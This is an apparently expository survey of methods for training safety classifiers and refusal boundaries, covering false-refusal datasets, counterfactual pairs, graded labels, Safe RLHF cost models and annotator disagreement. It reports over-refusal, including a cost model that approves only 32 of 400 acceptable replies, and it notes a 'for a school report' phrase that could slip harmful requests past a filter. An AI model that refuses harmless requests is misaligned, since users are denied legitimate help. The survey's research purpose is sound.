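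When these prompts and their answers made up about a tenth of Llama-3 8B's training examples, its success rate rose from 44.6% to 64.7% on OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts and from 57.4% to 98.8% on *FalseReject*'s own test. On four tests of harmful requests, the model still responded correctly at least 95% of the time. The much larger gain on *FalseReject*'s own test suggests that the model learned that dataset's style of prompt more thoroughly than the general distinction between harmful and harmless requests.

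The definition of success inflates these figures. A reply succeeds if it fully answers a harmless prompt, refuses a harmful one, or gives only the clearly safe part of an answer to either. A model that gave only the safe part every time would score 100% on both kinds of prompt without telling them apart. The training answers encourage this pattern, because they describe a safe and an unsafe reading of the prompt, answer the safe one and warn about the other. The study is good evidence that training on such answers reduces outright refusals, but weaker evidence that it improves the boundary the model learns.

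### Features that nobody thought to change

The condition $w \cdot (x_u - x_s) \ge 2$ also explains the main objection to pairs. A feature that is the same in both examples drops out of the difference, whether it is a misleading shortcut or relevant to the policy. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, give an example from SNLI in which the first sentence says that two children are eating pizza. If an editor changes "eating" to "drinking" in the second sentence, a model trained on that edit learns to compare the verbs. It may then miss another edit that changes "two children" to "three children".

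Researchers proved that, in a simple linear model, training on pairs can be worse than using no pairs at all if the edited features carry too little of the information about the correct label. They then looked for the effect in real data by sorting edits into six types, such as insertions, negations and changes of number. They trained the language model RoBERTa on either 700 pairs of one type or 1,400 ordinary examples. Compared with ordinary training, training on insertions raised accuracy on new insertions from 74.9% to 79.3% but lowered accuracy on negations from 69.3% to 55.0%.

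Pairs can even create shortcuts. People who edited SNLI sentences often added "not" to produce a contradiction, which made negation a stronger sign of contradiction than it had been in the original data. Joshi and He tested this with sentences that contained a negation but didn't contradict anything. Models trained on pairs got 49.6% of one such set right, while models trained on ordinary examples got 57.5%. A safety team could make the same mistake by adding "for a school report" to every harmful request to create the harmless version. The model might learn that the phrase makes a request acceptable, and anyone could then add it to a harmful request.

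### Pairs against the same number of ordinary examples

Pairs take work to make, so a fair test compares them with an equal number of ordinary labelled examples. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT, an older language model, on two versions of a training set, each with about 3,400 film reviews. Half the reviews were edited in one version and none in the other. They then tested how well BERT classified text from other sources.

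| Test | Pairs | Ordinary reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original film reviews | 88.5% | 90.2% |
| Edited film reviews | 95.1% | 86.1% |
| Amazon reviews | 85.1% | 80.0% |
| Twitter posts | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| Yelp reviews | 89.4% | 85.3% |

Training on pairs slightly lowered BERT's accuracy on the original kind of review and raised it everywhere else. Across five models and the three outside sources, training on pairs gave higher accuracy in 14 of 15 comparisons. Simpler models gained the most, because they had relied on words such as "romantic" and "horror". Editors left those words in place, so each appeared equally often in positive and negative reviews and no longer predicted either.

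The results were different for SNLI. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on either 8,300 ordinary sentence pairs or a set of the same size made up of 1,700 original pairs and their edited versions. On a broader collection of sentences, adding the edited pairs improved on training with the 1,700 originals alone, but no more than using 8,300 ordinary pairs did. On one test of negation, training with the edited pairs gave worse results than training on the 1,700 originals alone.

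One reason pairs don't help more may be that they vary less than ordinary examples. The edited set contained about 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set, because each edit repeats most of its original. Ordinary examples also vary in ways that nobody planned, and a larger collection covers more of them. Joshi and He found that pairs helped on new kinds of SNLI-style text only when there were fewer than about 2,000 examples. With the full set, BERT's accuracy was about the same with pairs (60.2%) as with ordinary examples (59.7%). RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, scored 70.0% with pairs and 73.8% with ordinary examples. Using more types of edit helped even when the total stayed at 1,400 examples.

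Pairs are therefore most likely to outperform ordinary examples when labels are scarce, when ordinary data contain a strong shortcut that the edits remove, and when the cases that matter lie close to the line. Refusal training often meets the last two conditions, since most harmful prompts sound alarming and most harmless ones don't. Xue and colleagues' results support this. Training on their cleaned requests prevented more false refusals than training on a far larger set of ordinary instructions, though the model also failed to refuse somewhat more harmful requests. None of the refusal experiments compared equal numbers of close pairs and ordinary examples, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

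Huang and colleagues argue that paying crowd workers to make pairs has no obvious value if editing an example takes as long as writing a new one. Language models can now edit examples cheaply, but someone still has to check that each verdict is right and that the edit changed only what it was meant to change.

Some researchers have tried to recover the lost variety with bigger edits. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) let a language model rewrite reviews more freely while keeping some resemblance to the originals. In some settings, training on these looser pairs worked better than training on people's minimal edits. *PairCFR* (2024) keeps the minimal edits but adds a contrastive loss much like the one in GOAL. Looser edits don't always help, as Xue and colleagues found when they paraphrased their cleaned requests. Looser edits add variety but make it harder for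 a model to tell which difference changed the verdict.

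## Can annotators report how close a case is?

Finding borderline cases and editing examples into pairs both give a learner more verdicts near the boundary. Annotators could also say, for example, which of two requests is closer to being forbidden. Learning theory gives a strong reason to ask them this, because under some conditions a few thousand answers are enough to work out the verdicts on a million cases.

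### Which of two cases is closer?

*Active classification with comparison queries* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2017) studies a learner that can ask for a verdict on one case or a comparison of two. Suppose $f(x)$ is positive for unsafe cases, negative for safe ones and zero on the boundary. A comparison shows whether $f(x_1) \ge f(x_2)$. Of two unsafe cases, the one with the lower $f$ is closer to the boundary.

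With two features and a straight line, choosing which cases to label may save nothing, as Dasgupta showed with points on a circle. Comparisons change that. In each round, the learner picks 30 cases at random, gets their verdicts and uses at most 30 comparisons to find the unsafe case $v$ closest to the line. Imagine a rubber band stretched around the unsafe cases, and let $u$ and $w$ be the corners on either side of $v$. Every point in the wedge that opens from $v$ through $u$ and $w$ has the form $x = v + s(u-v) + t(w-v)$, with $s$ and $t$ at least zero. Since $f$ is linear,

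$$f(x) = f(v) + s\,[f(u)-f(v)] + t\,[f(w)-f(v)].$$

The comparisons show that $f(u)$ and $f(w)$ are no lower than $f(v)$. So $f(x) \ge f(v) > 0$, and every point in the wedge is unsafe, however far the wedge extends. Verdicts alone would have shown this only for points inside the rubber band.

The learner does the same on the safe side. Each round has at least an even chance of settling half of the remaining cases. A pool of a million cases needs about 20 halvings, so the learner asks at most about 2,400 questions on average.

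Kane and colleagues explain this saving with the inference dimension, the smallest number $k$ such that, among any $k$ cases, at least one has a verdict that follows from what the learner knows about the others. For a threshold on a single scale, the inference dimension is 3, even without comparisons, because at least two of any three cases share a verdict, and the verdict on the one nearer the threshold determines the verdict on the other. For a straight-line boundary in two features, with comparisons, it is 5.

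When $k$ is small, the verdicts on most of a pool follow from a small random sample. Among any $4k+1$ cases, at least $3k+2$ have verdicts that follow from the rest. Each of the $4k+1$ cases is equally likely to have been drawn last, so the verdict on a new case has more than a three-in-four chance of following from $4k$ cases the learner has already asked about. The learner repeats this on the remaining cases, and the total number of questions grows only with $\log n$ for a pool of $n$ cases.

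With three or more features, the inference dimension can be infinite. Kane and colleagues constructed $n$ points where the boundary might separate any single point from the rest, or none, and where all of these possible boundaries rank the points in the same order. Comparisons therefore don't help the learner tell the boundaries apart, and it needs on the order of $n$ questions.

Extra assumptions restore the saving. One is that a limited number of bits can describe each case. Another is that every case lies at least $\gamma$ from the line and at most $\rho$ from the origin. With $d$ features, the number of questions is then roughly proportional to $d \log(\rho/\gamma) \log n$. For 1,000 features, $\rho/\gamma = 100$ and a million cases, this is about 130,000 questions, ignoring constants and smaller factors. The saving could therefore be modest for a model with thousands of internal features.

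These theorems concern the verdicts on cases already in the pool, which don't show where the line falls in the gap between the nearest safe and unsafe cases. Asking an annotator whether a safe or an unsafe case has the higher $f$ adds no information, because the unsafe one always does. Asking which is nearer to the line would help. In the earlier example, the policy's line is at 0.70 and the nearest cases are at 0.40 and 0.75. An annotator would say the unsafe case is nearer, so the line must be above the midpoint, 0.575. The same answer about 0.40 and an unsafe case at 0.95 would put the line above 0.675. Distant examples could then narrow the gap, which their verdicts can't do. But the annotator would have to judge distances on both sides of the line by the same measure, which is harder than saying which of two forbidden requests is worse.

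Annotators also make mistakes. *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (Hopkins, Kane and colleagues, 2020) allows each answer to be wrong with a probability of up to $1/2 - \lambda$ and assumes that repeating a question produces the same answer. Its method uses extra cases to sort a sample approximately. Few cases end up far from their true place, so the learner can trust comparisons between cases that are far apart in the sorted order. The learner declines to classify a small share of cases and, with high probability, is right about all the others. For two features, the number of questions still grows only as the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the share left unclassified, but the bound on that number contains the factor $1/\lambda^{10}$. If the error rate rises from 10% to 30%, $\lambda$ falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and the bound grows 1,024-fold.

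That result assumes that answers stay better than chance right up to the line. More realistically, they approach chance as a case nears the line, or as the two cases being compared get closer to each other. If the advantage over chance shrinks in proportion to the distance, any learner needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ questions in the worst case, which is the same rate as for random examples with perfect verdicts. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that the main benefit of comparisons is then reliability, not fewer questions.

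### What each kind of label measures

A developer can't ask annotators for $f$ directly, so graded labels rely on questions that people find easier to answer, each of which measures a different kind of distance.

Severity ratings measure harm. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) used Instagram comments that five workers had each rated as not cyberbullying, mild, moderate or severe. Ratings are quick to collect, but an annotator's standards can drift. After a run of vicious comments, a moderately offensive one may seem harmless.

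Best-worst scaling avoids this problem, because a desensitised annotator can still tell which comment is worse. In *Ruddit*, Hada, Sudhir and colleagues (2021) showed people four Reddit comments at a time and asked for the most and the least offensive. Those two choices settle the order of five of the six possible pairs. Each of the 6,000 comments appeared in eight sets, and six people judged each set, giving 48 judgements per comment. A comment's score is the share of times people chose it as most offensive minus the share of times they chose it as least offensive. Scores run from −1 to 1, but zero doesn't correspond to a policy boundary, and the same comment would score lower in a nastier collection.

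Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing Interval Variables via Faceted Rasch Measurement and Multitask Deep Learning*, built a hate-speech score from ten narrower questions, such as whether a comment insults, dehumanises or calls for violence. A Rasch model, which psychologists use to score tests, combines the answers. In its simplest form, the probability that rater $k$ answers yes to question $j$ about comment $i$ is

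$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j - \alpha_k)}},$$

where $\theta_i$ is how hateful the comment is, $\delta_j$ how much hatefulness the question requires and $\alpha_k$ how lenient the rater is. Take a comment with $\theta = 1$, a question about insults with $\delta = 0$ and one about violence with $\delta = 3$. An average rater ($\alpha = 0$) says yes to them 73% and 12% of the time, while a lenient one ($\alpha = 1$) does so 50% and 5% of the time. By estimating all three quantities together, the model keeps a lenient rater from making a comment look milder than it is. The result measures the intensity of hate, which is close to severity. Adding the same amount to every $\theta$ and $\delta$ changes no probability, so here too the zero is arbitrary.

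The share of annotators who object to a text measures their agreement. *Ruddit* describes an earlier set of Wikipedia comments labeled with the share of annotators who saw a personal attack, which kept a score of 1.0 distinct from one of 0.6. *Bielik Guard* was trained on such shares. In tests, its developers counted a text as harmful if at least 60% of annotators had flagged it, but they counted the model as flagging a text if its score was at least 50%. A model that predicted every share perfectly would therefore misclassify every text with a share between 50% and 60%.

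Larger models can supply soft scores too. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a dataset of images, requests and replies, sorts the requests and replies into five levels based on votes from three judge models. The two outer levels require a unanimous vote, and the three in between record different kinds of disagreement. These levels measure how much the judges disagree, so they don't reveal a mistake that all three judges make. A model that grades by a written rubric measures whatever the rubric describes.

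| Label | What it measures | Does it locate the policy's line? |
|---|---|---|
| Severity rating | amount of harm | only if the policy forbids everything above some level |
| Best-worst score | offensiveness relative to the other comments | no |
| Rasch score | intensity, corrected for lenient raters | no |
| Share who object | agreement among annotators | only if the policy follows a vote |
| Judge models' votes | agreement among models | only if the judges apply the policy |

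### How verdicts supply the zero

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) used both verdicts and comparisons to train a cost model, which scores how harmful each chatbot reply is. Crowdworkers labelled a reply safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked replies to the same prompt by harmlessness and, separately, by helpfulness.

The cost model $C$ treats each comparison as a noisy choice. If annotators judged reply $y_w$ more harmful than $y_l$, the model's probability for that choice is

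$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(C(y_w) - C(y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose a user asks about mixing cleaning products, and the possible replies are a warning with a cost of −2, an explanation of the chemistry with a cost of −1, and a recipe for poisoning someone with a cost of 1. The model then predicts that annotators will judge the recipe worse than the explanation 88% of the time. Adding 3 to each cost gives 1, 2 and 4 but leaves every such probability the same, because the formula uses only the differences between costs. Annotators' comparisons therefore can't show which set of costs is right, however many are collected. But a system that blocks replies with costs above zero would allow the warning and the explanation under the original costs and block all three replies under the new ones.

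To fix the zero, Dai and colleagues imagine a reply $y_0$ that lies exactly on the line and has a cost of 0. An unsafe verdict then amounts to a comparison in which $y$ is worse than $y_0$, with probability $\sigma(C(y))$. A safe verdict is the reverse, with probability $\sigma(-C(y))$. If $s$ is 1 for an unsafe reply and −1 for a safe one, the loss for a pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(C(y_w) - C(y_l)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_w C(y_w)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_l C(y_l)\big).$$

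If the warning and the explanation are labeled safe and the recipe unsafe, their three verdict terms add up to 0.75 with the original costs and 3.46 with the shifted ones, so training favors the original costs. But any shift that keeps the explanation's cost below zero and the recipe's above it still agrees with the verdicts, so the verdicts alone don't determine where zero falls between those two costs.

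Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that comparisons can cause a safe reply to be scored as unsafe. When annotators compare two safe replies, they must mark one as more harmful, and the loss raises its cost. In the paper's example, one safe reply has a cost of −0.9, and annotators consistently judge a second safe reply to be worse. The example counts one safe-or-unsafe verdict for each reply and one comparison for each pair, so five replies give five verdicts and ten comparisons. The loss is then lowest when the second reply's cost is about 0.1, which is on the unsafe side.

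The loss above counts differently, because it includes both verdicts again in every pair. For the reply in question, comparisons and verdicts then have equal weight, and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\sigma(C_2) = \sigma(C_1 - C_2), \quad \text{so} \quad C_2 = \frac{C_1}{2} = -0.45.$$

In this example, then, the comparisons pull the reply towards the line but not across it.

Pandit and colleagues also have experimental evidence. They trained a classifier on 2,500 replies labelled only with verdicts, then had it and Dai and colleagues' cost model judge a chatbot's replies to the 450 XSTest prompts. Human readers approved 400 replies, the new classifier 412 and the cost model 32. The cost model clearly has a serious problem, but the comparisons may not be the cause. The new classifier may have done better because its training data deliberately included safe replies with alarming words.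 A zero point set too low in the cost model would also produce this pattern, and moving the cut-off would test that.

In their own test, by contrast, Dai and colleagues found an advantage for comparisons. Chatbot training improved harmlessness much less when they replaced the cost model with a classifier trained only on verdicts. GPT-4 judged the results by comparing replies, so the experiment shows that comparisons gave a better training signal, but not that they put the safety boundary in a better place.

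Annotators can also report how much better one reply is than another. For the chatbots in *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) had them grade each preference, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better", and turned the grade into a required margin $m$. With $r$ as the score for quality, $y_c$ as the chosen reply and $y_r$ as the rejected one, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(y_c) - r(y_r) - m\big).$$

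If the scores differ by 2, the loss is 0.13 with no margin and 0.31 with a margin of 1, so training pushes the scores of clearly different replies further apart. The paper reports that accuracy on helpfulness improved, especially for pairs that were easy to tell apart, and that scores became more extreme. This helps little near a safety boundary. The margin also applies only to the difference between two replies' scores, so the loss still doesn't determine where zero falls on the scale.

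### Do graded labels improve the learned line?

*FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test. The team had a large model score requests and replies from 0 to 100 using a written severity rubric, then trained a guard model on the scores. Each example already had a verdict of safe or unsafe, and the team used these verdicts to correct the scores, rescaling those of safe examples to 0–40 and those of unsafe examples to 40–100. A raw score of 70 became 28 for a safe example and 82 for an unsafe one. The verdicts fixed the dividing point at 40, just as they fix the zero in the cost model.

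The test set has five severity tiers, from benign to extreme, and three policies. The strict policy allows only benign cases, the moderate one also allows low severity, and the loose one allows moderate severity as well. The table gives each model's average F1 across the three policies and its lowest F1 on any one of them. F1 combines precision and recall for unsafe cases. Each model could use a different threshold for each policy.

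| Training labels | Requests: average | Requests: worst | Replies: average | Replies: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | 64.3 | 59.5 | 64.6 | 56.2 |
| Verdicts turned into random soft scores | 64.6 | 51.9 | 58.5 | 46.7 |
| Severity scores corrected by verdicts | 77.9 | 72.3 | 77.7 | 74.1 |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning | 81.8 | 78.3 | 80.3 | 75.8 |

The random soft scores averaged 20 for safe examples and 80 for unsafe ones, but carried no information about the individual case. They brought no overall benefit, so the improvement in the next row doesn't come from softer targets alone. It may come partly from the written reasoning that accompanied the severity scores. The test's tiers also follow the same kind of rubric as the training scores, which favours the models in the last two rows.

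The verdict-trained model in the table is also a weak baseline. Qwen3Guard, which was trained on many more examples, averaged 75.1 on requests and 76.6 on replies in the same test, close to the scores of the model with corrected severity scores. On requests, Qwen3Guard scored 83.0 and the full FlexGuard model 84.0 under the strict policy, compared with 67.1 and 78.3 under the loose policy. Severity scores therefore helped mainly when the policy changed. On public tests with one fixed set of verdicts, FlexGuard and Qwen3Guard in its lenient setting both averaged 84.0 on requests.

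*BingoGuard* (2025) provides similar evidence. Adding severity levels to the model's training had little or no effect on how well it separated safe replies from unsafe ones, although learning to separate them did help it predict severity.

The share of annotators who choose each label has a similar record. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that a model should learn the full spread of annotators' answers because a majority label misstates the target. To measure what this adds, Bisharat and colleagues trained otherwise identical models on either majority severity labels or shares. They then compared the predicted shares with the real ones using the Brier score, which is based on squared differences. Lower scores are better, and they estimate that sampling noise makes a score below 0.069 unattainable.

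The majority-trained model started at 0.294. Temperature scaling alone reduced this to 0.182, and a richer adjustment fitted to majority labels reduced it to 0.164. Fitting that adjustment to the annotators' shares instead gave 0.144, and training the model on the shares as well gave 0.137. Most of the improvement came without graded labels. On two other datasets, about irony and abuse, fitting the adjustment to shares added nothing beyond temperature scaling.

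The share-trained model was only slightly better at picking the majority label, with an average F1 across the three severity levels of 0.696, compared with 0.685. All the comments in this comparison already counted as cyberbullying, so the comparison tests the divisions between mild, moderate and severe, not the line between bullying and acceptable comments.

None of these experiments compares graded labels with as many verdicts as the same money would buy, and such a comparison could well favour verdicts. *Ruddit* needed 95,255 annotations, each covering four comments, to score 6,000 comments. With the same number of annotations, a developer could get single verdicts on about 95,000 comments, or verdicts on a smaller set of cases chosen near the boundary. But graded information sometimes requires almost no extra annotation. Bisharat and colleagues' adjustment worked almost as well (0.146)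 when they fitted it with one label per comment instead of five, because it estimates only 12 numbers from the whole collection.

### Severe but borderline, mild but clear

If a filter blocks by severity alone, any threshold low enough to block the request for an insult about someone's hairy back also blocks the earlier safety question about bleach vapour in a small bathroom, because that question concerns a possible death. The same problem arises whenever a policy allows a case more severe than one it forbids.

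Rubrics sometimes hide this conflict by combining the quantities in one scale. Ding and colleagues' tiers depend on how clear the intent is, how complete the harmful action is and how far the harm would reach. A vague request about something catastrophic and an explicit request about something petty could end up in the same tier for opposite reasons. Separate scales, like those Anthropic used for agents' actions, avoid this. A developer can also ask annotators which case is closer to breaking the policy, but the annotators would need to know the policy well.

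### How consistently people grade

Individual ratings of severity are noisy. In Bisharat and colleagues' data, all five workers chose the same level for only 4.1% of the cyberbullying comments that had a clear most common level, even though a rubric gave an example of each level. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than by chance, was 0.32 for the whole collection and 0.19 for the three severity levels alone. It was lower for the severity levels because people agree more easily that a comment is harmless than on how bad a harmful one is. Subjectivity probably explains much of the disagreement.

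Annotators agree more on coarser distinctions. When Ferrao and colleagues had several people label the same prompt on their four-point scale, most disagreements were between neighbouring levels and didn't cross from safe to harmful. For the safe-or-harmful verdict alone, Cohen's kappa was 0.55, which is moderate agreement for difficult prompts.

Raters also agree more on how cases rank by severity than on the exact tier of each case. The model that scored Ding and colleagues' training data chose the same severity tier as human annotators for 69.9% of requests and 63.2% of replies, before the correction by verdicts. But its scores had rank correlations of 0.83 and 0.81 with the human tiers, so many of the mismatches must have been small.

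Averaging can make graded labels reliable, at a price. Hada and colleagues randomly split the judgements of each set of comments in half, computed scores from each half and found a correlation of 0.88. Each half contained about 24 judgements per comment. If a single judgement has reliability $r_1$, the average of $n$ has

$$r_n = \frac{n\,r_1}{1 + (n-1)\,r_1},$$

according to the standard Spearman–Brown formula. With $n = 24$ and $r_n = 0.88$, $r_1$ is only about 0.23. People can therefore produce a dependable ranking as a group, while one person's answer about one case says little.

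Comparisons between chatbot replies look similar. Dai and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed with each other on safety 66.5% of the time, when chance would give about 50%. If each worker is right with probability $p$ and their mistakes are independent, then $p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.665$, which makes $p$ about 0.79 and Hopkins and colleagues' $\lambda$ about 0.29. Their bound on the number of questions is then about 27 times the bound for annotators who are right 90% of the time. For pairs of replies that are almost equally harmful, $p$ will be lower.

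## What if people disagree about borderline cases?

A verdict on a case near the policy's line narrows the gap more than a verdict on a clear case, but it is also more likely to be wrong. Suppose annotators place each request on the earlier danger scale with a random, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 0.05. With the line at 0.70, they would misjudge a request at 0.50 about once in 30,000 tries, one at 0.65 16% of the time and one at 0.69 42% of the time. If a learner repeatedly queries the middle of the gap, it soon reaches cases that annotators judge correctly only slightly more than half the time.

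### Blends of two digits

Lang and Baum ran into this problem in 1992, when they tested a learner that made up its own questions. It started with two images of handwritten digits, such as a 5 and a 7, and searched the blends between them for the boundary. According to Bary's 2015 thesis, *Learning Using Local Membership Queries*, which quotes the original paper, Lang and Baum expected mistakes if people had to label each blend, so they let people scan through the blends with a mouse and click on one at the edge of recognisability.

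The results were poor. Three standard methods, which used more real digits instead of people's clicks, did better. So did a line that bisected the segment between the two original images at a right angle, which is where the maximum-margin rule would put it. Only a randomly tilted line through the midpoint did worse. Lang and Baum suspected that the task was beyond human competence. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997), in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, describe the typical blend as a "random-looking blur" and say that people's answers about it were very inconsistent.

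Bary objects that scanning blends is unintuitive and that the learner used no further real examples. The lack of examples may explain why the learner did worse than the standard methods, but not why it did worse than the bisecting line, which had only the same two images.

One way to avoid meaningless questions is to ask only about cases that differ slightly from real ones, much as contrast pairs do. For example, people really ask how quickly bleach vapour becomes dangerous in a small bathroom. But annotators can fully understand such a request and still disagree about whether a policy allows it.

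### Learning from unreliable answers

In 1995, Blum and colleagues proposed a model in which answers may be wrong only for cases close to the boundary. In this model, ordinary examples are never that close.

On the danger scale, bisection still works under these conditions. If answers are unreliable within a distance $r$ of the line $\theta$, a "safe" answer about a case at $a$ guarantees only that $a < \theta + r$, and an "unsafe" answer about one at $b$ guarantees only that $b > \theta - r$. The learner keeps halving the gap between $a$ and $b$, so once the gap is negligible, the learned threshold must lie within $r$ of $\theta$. With $\theta = 0.70$ and $r = 0.05$, wrong answers could move the learned threshold as far as 0.65 or 0.75. Blum and colleagues showed that some more complicated boundaries also remain learnable, such as a region where two straight-line conditions both hold. However,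 the model assumes that ordinary examples fall outside the unreliable band, and it gives no guarantee for the user requests that fall inside it.

Angluin and colleagues compared two kinds of unreliable annotator: one who sometimes says "I don't know" but is otherwise right, and one who sometimes gives a wrong verdict. Both repeat the same answer when the learner repeats a question, so asking again doesn't help. The researchers proved that if a learner can efficiently learn a class of rules from annotators who give wrong verdicts, it can also learn that class from annotators who admit ignorance. For one class of rules, learning from wrong verdicts took vastly more questions. These results are a good argument for giving annotators an "unsure" option, although the proofs let the learner propose a complete rule and receive a counterexample if it is wrong, and nobody could reliably supply those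 counterexamples for a real policy.

### Carelessness, unclear rules and values

Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three reasons for disagreement, which are that annotators may do the task badly, the policy may be unclear, or people may hold different values. There is evidence of all three in DICES, a set of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the US judge the chatbot's last reply in each of 350 conversations in *DICES Dataset*. The raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias and other problems, and a single "yes" meant the conversation was labelled unsafe.

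The researchers discarded the work of 19 raters (15%) for reasons such as finishing suspiciously quickly or giving every conversation the same label. Aroyo and colleagues say that most datasets have three to five raters per conversation. If careless raters were equally common in those datasets and nobody removed them, more than half of the conversations with five raters would have at least one careless rater.

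Oesterling and colleagues looked for unclear parts of the policy by fitting a short list of if-then rules to each rater's labels and comparing it with a list fitted to the experts' labels. Some raters called a reply unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject instead of rejecting an offensive remark. Others objected when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled such replies safe, but the policy didn't clearly cover either situation. The comparison appears to include the 19 discarded raters, so a few of the unusual rules may reflect carelessness.

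Comparing groups of raters gives evidence of different values. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responded kindly before steering the talk to Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. College-educated raters, unlike those with less education, objected to a suggestion of tea for a cough. These are single examples, and the researchers don't claim that age or education caused the difference. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier findings that raters' moral values predict their safety labels better than their demographic group does. Its own analysis found that culture matters even in general safety datasets not designed to provoke cultural disagreement.

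Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet reliably separate sincere differences from noise. The distinction matters because collecting more labels resolves only some kinds of disagreement. The next table shows what happens to a majority vote when each annotator makes independent mistakes 20% of the time, and when 60% of annotators read an unclear rule one way and 40% read it the other way.

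| Annotators per case | Majority is wrong (20% careless mistakes) | Majority follows the less common reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 32% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 25% |
| 101 | almost never | 2% |

A few extra labels remove most careless mistakes, provided that annotators don't all make the same one. If the rule is unclear, though, and each case has five annotators, two nearly identical requests would get opposite verdicts about 43% of the time. With 101 annotators the verdicts would be consistent, but they would follow the more popular reading of the rule, which may not be the one the policy's writers intended.

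In DICES, even with 104 raters per conversation, the majority's verdict differed from the experts' on 34% of conversations. The experts said unsafe and the majority said safe on 30%, and the reverse happened on only 4%. Random mistakes wouldn't be so lopsided, and another hundred raters from the same population would probably change few of the verdicts.

### Three psychiatrists

Using experts instead of a crowd doesn't necessarily produce agreement. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies about mental health on eight qualities, using a detailed rubric. Although the psychiatrists first practised together for 90 minutes, only about 27% of the variation in their scores came from real differences between the replies. They disagreed most about replies that might encourage hallucinations or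 suicidal thoughts, and least about those on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

The psychiatrists disagreed in consistent ways. One gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 out of 5 for how well they made the chatbot's limits clear. Another gave 170 replies a 4, and the first psychiatrist gave 163 of those a 2. Interviews showed that the stricter psychiatrist wanted the chatbot to state that it was an AI and not a professional, while the more lenient one was satisfied if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to offer therapy. Averaging a 2 and a 4 gives a 3, which reflects neither standard.

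Jafari and colleagues argue that more raters can't resolve such disagreement. More raters would make the average stable: by the Spearman–Brown formula, the average rating from twenty similar psychiatrists would have a reliability of about 0.88. But it would still combine incompatible standards. The researchers also see the dispute over disclaimers as an irreducible conflict of values, although one more sentence in the rubric could have specified whether a reply needs a disclaimer. Both psychiatrists could then have applied the same rule, even if one of them thought it was bad. The policy's writers have to decide what the rule should be, and they can't find the answer by collecting more verdicts.

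### Putting the policy into words

Developers can generate training cases from a written policy, as Anthropic does for its constitutional classifiers. A change in the wording, such as Anthropic's rewrite of its biology rules, can then change thousands of labels at once.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe a longer process for training the chatbot itself. They divided Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, into sections and generated situations in which a user faces a difficult choice, such as how to settle a copyright dispute over AI-generated work. Claude drafted and revised the user's message, then wrote an answer with an extra instruction to follow the constitution. Finally, it reviewed the whole conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit that section.

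A developer can also give the policy to the classifier at run time. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard (2025) takes a policy as input along with the text to judge, much as the Claude Code checker follows a written prompt. The operator can then change the rules by editing a document, without new labels or retraining. However, according to *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026), such models have to be larger and slower than a small model trained for one policy, and they are less accurate. They can also still draw the line in the wrong place if the policy doesn't define words such as "offensive", because they then depend on what they have learned about those words.

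### Generating borderline cases and debating them

BARRED combines the two approaches by using a large model that can read a policy to produce training data for a small model that can't. It needs only a task description and a few unlabelled examples. The large model, GPT-5-mini, first lists the ways cases can vary, then many possible values for each. For every training case, BARRED picks one of these values and a verdict at random, and GPT-5-mini writes a borderline case that should have that verdict, with a justification.

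Three copies of GPT-5-mini then debate the verdict. One, the advocate, always defends it, and the other two judge it for up to two rounds. If both judges agree with the verdict in either round, the case enters the training set. If not, GPT-5-mini revises the case in response to their criticism and tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

Mazza and Levi tested this on four tasks, with 1,000 generated cases for each. The table gives accuracy on test cases that people wrote, selected or labelled. GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-safeguard received the policy as text.

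| Task | GPT-4.1-nano, untrained | gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4.1-nano, trained with BARRED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect users who repeat themselves | 52% | 89% | 94% | 96% |
| Never reveal employees' GPS locations | 70% | 77% | 87% | 87% |
| Check research plans against instructions | 52% | 87% | 92% | 93% |
| Detect health advice | 80% | 75% | 73% | 89% |

The small model improved greatly on three tasks and somewhat on the fourth. On the first three, its lead over GPT-5-mini was at most two points, or about three test cases, so the main benefit there is a cheaper and faster filter. On health advice, it was 16 points more accurate than the model that produced its training data. Writing a case to fit a chosen verdict may be easier than judging a case someone else wrote.

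In a separate comparison, accuracy on the human test fell from 85% to 58% without the check, and to 53% when a single model criticised and revised its own cases.

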